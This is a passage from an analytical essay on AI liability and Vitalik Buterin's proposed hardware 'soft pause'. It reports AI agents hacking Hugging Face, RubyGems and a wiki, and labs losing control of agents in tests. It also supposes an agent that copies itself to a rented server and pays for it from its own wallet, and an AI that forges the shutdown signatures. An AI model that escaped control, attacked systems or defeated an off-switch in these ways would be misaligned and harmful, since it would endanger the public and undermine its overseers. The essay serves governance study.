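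According to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and the company disclosed neither incident until outside researchers found them. It probably had no legal duty to report them, because state laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of much more serious events, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

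Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences and for a public record of what the agents did. He told CBS in August that policymakers should think about the legal framework for this new kind of risk. By September he thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient (Bolt 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*).

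On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied in a statement that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, since American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

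The penalties might be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, only 27 of which it had disclosed publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count differently and reach a much larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders California seeks may matter more to the company than the penalties.

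California knew whom to sue, but Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines a case where that would be harder to establish, in which an agent copies itself to a rented server and pays the bill from a digital wallet only it can use. Nobody has documented such an agent, but if one appeared, its origin might be impossible to trace. Buterin's equipment rule might not help either, because the agent would have rented the server, not taken it over.

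### Lawsuits instead of regulation

By September 2026 the question was whether liability could replace regulation altogether. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had said they agreed. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar, welcomed a voluntary pause but told the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which quotes Sacks, is unsympathetic to him but agrees that liability is a key issue, because technology companies have spent decades leaving other people to bear the costs of their products.

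Sacks also promoted an interview with Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir. According to Marcus, Lonsdale wanted AI companies to pay for the damage they cause and used this to argue against regulating them. There are serious arguments for that view. Licensing could concentrate power, as Buterin feared, and large companies are usually better than small ones at dealing with agencies. Senator Josh Hawley made a related argument at a hearing in 2023. He said that industries usually end up controlling their regulators, and he proposed letting injured people sue instead.

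Marcus, who was a witness at that hearing, replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. He gave much the same answer in 2026, citing aviation as an industry that needs both regulation and liability. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that clear liability was the only way the industry might actually slow down. Hawley now supports both regulation and liability.

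The attack provides some evidence for each side. California sued within four months and needed no new AI law to do so, which supports Sacks. But no court has ruled yet, and the direct victim preferred not to sue. Marcus has the better argument about reporting, because people cannot sue over incidents they never hear about, and a duty to report incidents is a form of regulation.

Even supporters of liability disagree about whether existing law is enough. Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent think existing law works better than new rules would. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems. Stanciuc reports that Congress has proposals for both main liability standards. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable steps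 to limit their models' hacking abilities, while a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them strictly liable.

Buterin wrote his essay twenty months before this dispute, and his position falls between the two sides. Like Sacks, he would try liability before requiring anyone to get permission to build AI. But he does not claim that existing law is sufficient, and his rule for equipment owners would almost certainly need new legislation. He also agrees with Marcus that lawsuits may not be enough, and describes liability as an incomplete stopgap. Marcus would add regulation like that for aircraft, while Buterin would add a way to cut the world's supply of computing power.

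## The hardware "soft pause" as a stronger measure

Buterin wrote that he would choose a hardware soft pause if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability rules. The goal of the pause is to be able to cut the world's available compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years.

Buterin does not say what would convince him that liability is too weak. He could not wait for it to fail, because the disasters it handles worst would leave nobody to sue. Someone would have to judge this beforehand, perhaps because companies kept losing control of their models despite lawsuits.

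Building the ability to pause is a separate decision from using it. Buterin argues that the ability alone would do developers little harm. It would be used if there were warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree to build the ability to pause.

The research organisation RAND reasons similarly. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND thinks the United States should keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. It recommends investing in ways to see who has compute and to verify possible agreements. But RAND also wants to secure an American advantage, while Buterin wants a switch that favours nobody.

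### How the chips would work

The simplest way to arrange a pause is for governments to register large stocks of AI hardware, verify their locations, and order the owners to switch them off when needed. Buterin mentions this version but prefers one in which the hardware stops automatically.

Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in all industrial AI hardware. Every week, three major international bodies would each issue a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The chip would let the machine keep running only if it received all three. Any one body could start a pause by not signing, and machines everywhere would shut down within about a week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties.

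The same signatures would work on every machine, so the three bodies could not keep one company's or army's machines running without doing the same for everyone else. Buterin sees this as a big advantage over legal orders, which governments can fill with exemptions. The bodies could still announce a pause and secretly pass their signatures to a favoured user. To prevent this, Buterin suggests an optional rule that the chip require a mathematical proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them.

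The design also needs a clock that the owner cannot change, which Buterin does not discuss. If the owner could set the clock back, the chip might accept last week's signatures forever. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method that is harder to cheat. Each chip produces a random number that its next authorisation must include, so an old authorisation is useless. But each authorisation works on only one chip, so the method gives up the equal treatment that Buterin wants, because the issuer could exempt a favoured customer.

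Buterin leaves out consumer hardware because he does not want spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops. He also doesn't want to force harsh measures on small countries, and a target of 90 to 99 percent leaves room for both exceptions. He adds that people would resist extending the scheme to their own devices because going online every week for a signature would be so annoying. This last argument is weak because most laptops and phones are online all the time and could fetch a signature without their owners noticing.

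### How much time it would buy

Buterin argues that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That seems optimistic. Covid vaccines took about a year instead of the usual ten or so, and scientists already knew roughly how to make them.

He also has a more direct reason for cutting compute. An AI's quality depends heavily on it, especially in the early versions of a new approach, so a 10-fold to 100-fold cut could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast struggle against the people trying to stop it. A weekly signature is rather slow for this, because the AI might have several days before its machines shut down.

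During a pause, researchers would also keep finding ways to do more with the compute that remained. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a pause divides compute by *k*, and each unit of compute becomes *g* times as useful every year, the improvement cancels the cut after *t* years:

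*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

With *g* at 13, a 10-fold cut holds back dangerous capabilities for about 0.9 years and a 100-fold cut for about 1.8 years. After that, the remaining machines could do as much as the whole stock could when the pause began, so dangerous capabilities would start to advance again even if the pause continued. These delays are close to the one to two years Buterin has in mind.

However, costs fall partly because chips get cheaper, which doesn't help anyone whose chips won't run. Epoch AI measured how quickly the cost of repeating an achievement falls, and new achievements may follow a different pattern. A pause would also slow progress, because researchers need compute for experiments. If the yearly gain dropped from 13-fold to 3.6-fold, progress would take about 1.8 and 3.6 years to offset the two cuts. The simple calculation therefore probably understates how long a pause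 would work, unless AI had already become very good at improving itself with little compute.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expects whatever a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. If a large cluster has a million times the computing power of a laptop, Epoch AI's figure of 13-fold yearly gains would close the gap in 5.4 years. The soft pause does not cover laptops, and no court could find everyone running a dangerous model at home. The delay is worth having mainly if people use it to build defences, some of which liability would encourage.

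### What happens when the pause ends

Chip factories could keep producing hardware during a pause. The new hardware would not run without signatures, but owners could store it and start it all at once when signing resumed.

The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 faces a related objection. According to Eclibra's Russian-language analysis *90 страниц против одной реплики* (2026), the plan would cap compute at the equivalent of 30 million Nvidia H100 chips and halt training until the end of 2029, but the stock of chips would still grow about 100-fold by 2033. Eclibra reports an estimate that every 10-fold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times faster.

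Buterin's pause is much shorter, so the effect should be smaller. If the stock of chips tripled before the pause ended, the same estimate implies an explosion about twice as fast. That could still cancel part of the pause's benefit, depending on how much people had learned about safety by then.

A gradual restart would help, but it would be awkward under Buterin's design because the same signatures start every machine. The bodies could sign for one week in ten, then one in five, and so on. This would limit average computing use, but it would be very inconvenient for a hospital or bank that needed its AI every day. Buterin does not discuss how a pause would harm such users.

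### Three bodies with a veto

Since the chip needs all three signatures, any one body could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, and an accident could do the same. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of failing to sign in any given week because of a cyberattack, a lost key or a budget dispute, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 14 percent. Buterin's claim that the switch would do little harm before anyone used it depends on the signers being far more reliable than that.

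Requiring two signatures out of three would lower the yearly chance of an accidental pause to under 0.02 percent, but two bodies could then keep AI running over the objections of the third, which might be the only one without military ties. Allowing a few weeks' grace would also prevent accidental pauses, but it would slow the response in an emergency.

The veto would also give each body a lot of power, which is a problem for a philosophy of spreading power. A body could demand money or political concessions for its signature, or a government could pressure a body with offices in its capital. Buterin can reply that no signer could use the veto to get ahead of its rivals in AI, because it could only stop everybody at once. That makes some kinds of abuse less attractive, but threatening to stop everybody could still be very useful to someone who depends little on AI.

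### Old hardware, tampering and rival states

Machines already in use do not have the trusted chip, so a government that wanted to pause next month could not use it to switch them off. If the world's stock of AI compute triples every year and every new machine has the chip, a third of the stock is still uncontrolled after one year. The controlled share reaches 90 percent after just over two years and 99 percent after just over four. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the world could make a 90 percent cut in early 2029 and a 99 percent cut in early 2031. Buterin's own five-year case, counted from January 2025, ends between those dates, in January 2030. The shift would go faster as old machines wear out, but designing the new ones would take time.

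The difference between a 90 percent cut and a 99 percent cut could be important. Eclibra gives 1.5 million H100 equivalents as enough for a secret project. If the world had 30 million, a 90 percent cut would leave 3 million, twice what the project needed, while a 99 percent cut would leave 300,000. Much of the remainder would be scattered among small owners, but a government could collect old machines before the pause began.

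A government could also remove or disable the trusted chip, especially if it had a laboratory and plenty of time. To prevent this, Petrie proposes spreading thousands of separate security circuits across each AI chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Buterin also relies on random inspections. These would have to include military sites, where governments are least willing to let foreigners in.

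An AI that could forge the signatures might not need to tamper with the chip. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* (December 2026) that US agencies and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist even quantum computers, after recent advances in breaking codes. If somebody broke a signature scheme built permanently into millions of machines, it would be hard to replace. Manufacturers could make the scheme replaceable, but then they would have to stop anyone from installing a fake one.

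The chip industry has its own reasons to object. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia argued that kill switches in its chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also had sales to protect, since Chinese regulators had just summoned it over possible hidden security risks in the H20, a chip it made for China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that May, would have required exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

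Buterin's design deals with part of this problem. China has less reason to reject a switch that also binds American machines and needs a signature from a body it trusts than one that only Washington controls. But China makes its own AI chips, so it would have to install the switch itself and let others check, as would the United States. Buterin admits that getting countries to cooperate is hard work, and he does not explain how to do it.

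### Limiting everyone equally

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should win first and set the terms rather than seek an agreement between equals. As Buterin describes the plan, America would race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to sign a protocol limiting how many machines it could run. A large lead would also give America time to work on safety without fear of being overtaken.

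Buterin thought this risked combining the dangers of a race with those of centralised power. He wrote that if limits are necessary, it is better to "limit everyone on an equal footing". He has the same complaint about export controls, which are based on trusting one side but not the other.

Cutting every country's compute by the same percentage would not make them equal. If America had 70 percent of the world's compute before a 90 percent cut, it would still have about 70 percent afterwards. A country that was behind might welcome the time to catch up, while the leader would give up much more compute in absolute terms. The rule is still fairer than Aschenbrenner's because the limit applies to both sides.

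Nearly two years later, Buterin made a similar objection to a plan for companies. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom he has admired since his teens, had criticised an approach called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, people who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave and warn the public. Alexander wanted to preserve what he calls Plan C, which Buterin summarises in four steps:

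1. Companies that take alignment seriously, meaning the task of making AI act on human values, race to widen their lead over companies that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Buterin accepts that the plan makes sense to those pursuing it, but he objects on the principle, learned partly from Alexander's own essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test if every company thinks it is the responsible one. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warned that such companies might see one another's faster work or weaker safeguards as threats, and that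 the plan could turn into another race. The soft pause passes the test more easily because each side wants the others to do what it does.

The plan also needs a long enough lead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A company with an unreleased model might be further ahead, and rivals with closed models might be closer behind. But if seven months is about right, Plan C would leave much less time for safety work than the one to two years Buterin wants.

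### Alexander's reply

Alexander would prefer a pause to a race. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he wrote that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause, and his second is for the companies most concerned about alignment to pause together. Something like the soft pause would fit his first choice. He and Buterin disagree mainly about what responsible people should do if no agreement is reached.

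Alexander compares the situation to nuclear weapons. He would welcome a treaty under which everyone disarmed, but he doesn't think any country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. Nor would he ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. Pace compares it, less flatteringly, to an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

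The right comparison depends on how likely a careful company is to succeed. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, but a company may cause the disaster just by finishing a superintelligence it can't control. Alexander's fallback could save many lives if careful companies have a much better chance than careless ones, but if they all have poor odds, racing mostly makes the danger arrive sooner.

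In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz criticised Alexander's post but agreed that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes involve a fallback like Plan C. He doubted that moderate forms of SURA would damage that fallback, since people who quit and raise the alarm may help with both plans.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a compromise in which one leading company would stop its research into stronger models, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if others did not follow. This avoids the permanent surrender that worries Alexander. Irving admits that conditional promises are difficult for companies because the evidence about what their rivals are doing is ambiguous. Buterin's chips would remove much of that ambiguity for machines that have them, since everyone would lose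 the signatures in the same week.

Buterin's more recent proposals divide control in other ways. One EconoTimes article describes a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. Like the three signatures, it would need several parties to cooperate, but it would restrict only that model and not the rest of the world's compute. Another, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), adds public access to models, widely shared defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Neither article mentions liability or the hardware pause, so they don't show whether Buterin still favours either.

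### Amodei's shorter wait

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but proposed a milder delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Among other measures, the law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. During the wait, companies could keep running their chips and selling their existing models. Buterin's pause would shut down most industrial AI and last roughly four to twelve times as long. But Amodei's wait could apply again with each much stronger model, so the delays would add up.

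Two waits would together delay a company by four to six months, about as long as the lead Hedlin cites, so American companies would want Chinese companies to follow the same rule. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, which is closer to the licensing Buterin distrusts.

After Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, the software engineer Jake Gold proposed a different law to slow the industry. His *An open letter to Dario* (2026) would require any model a company offers to the public to be open-weight. This would probably weaken the incentive to race, because competitors could use an expensive new model on the day of its release. It would also spread power, as Buterin wants. But Gold would exempt models that companies use only internally, which are the ones most likely to help build their successors.

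Amodei's wait would cover them. Unlike the soft pause, it needs no new hardware, so it could begin as soon as a legislature passed it.
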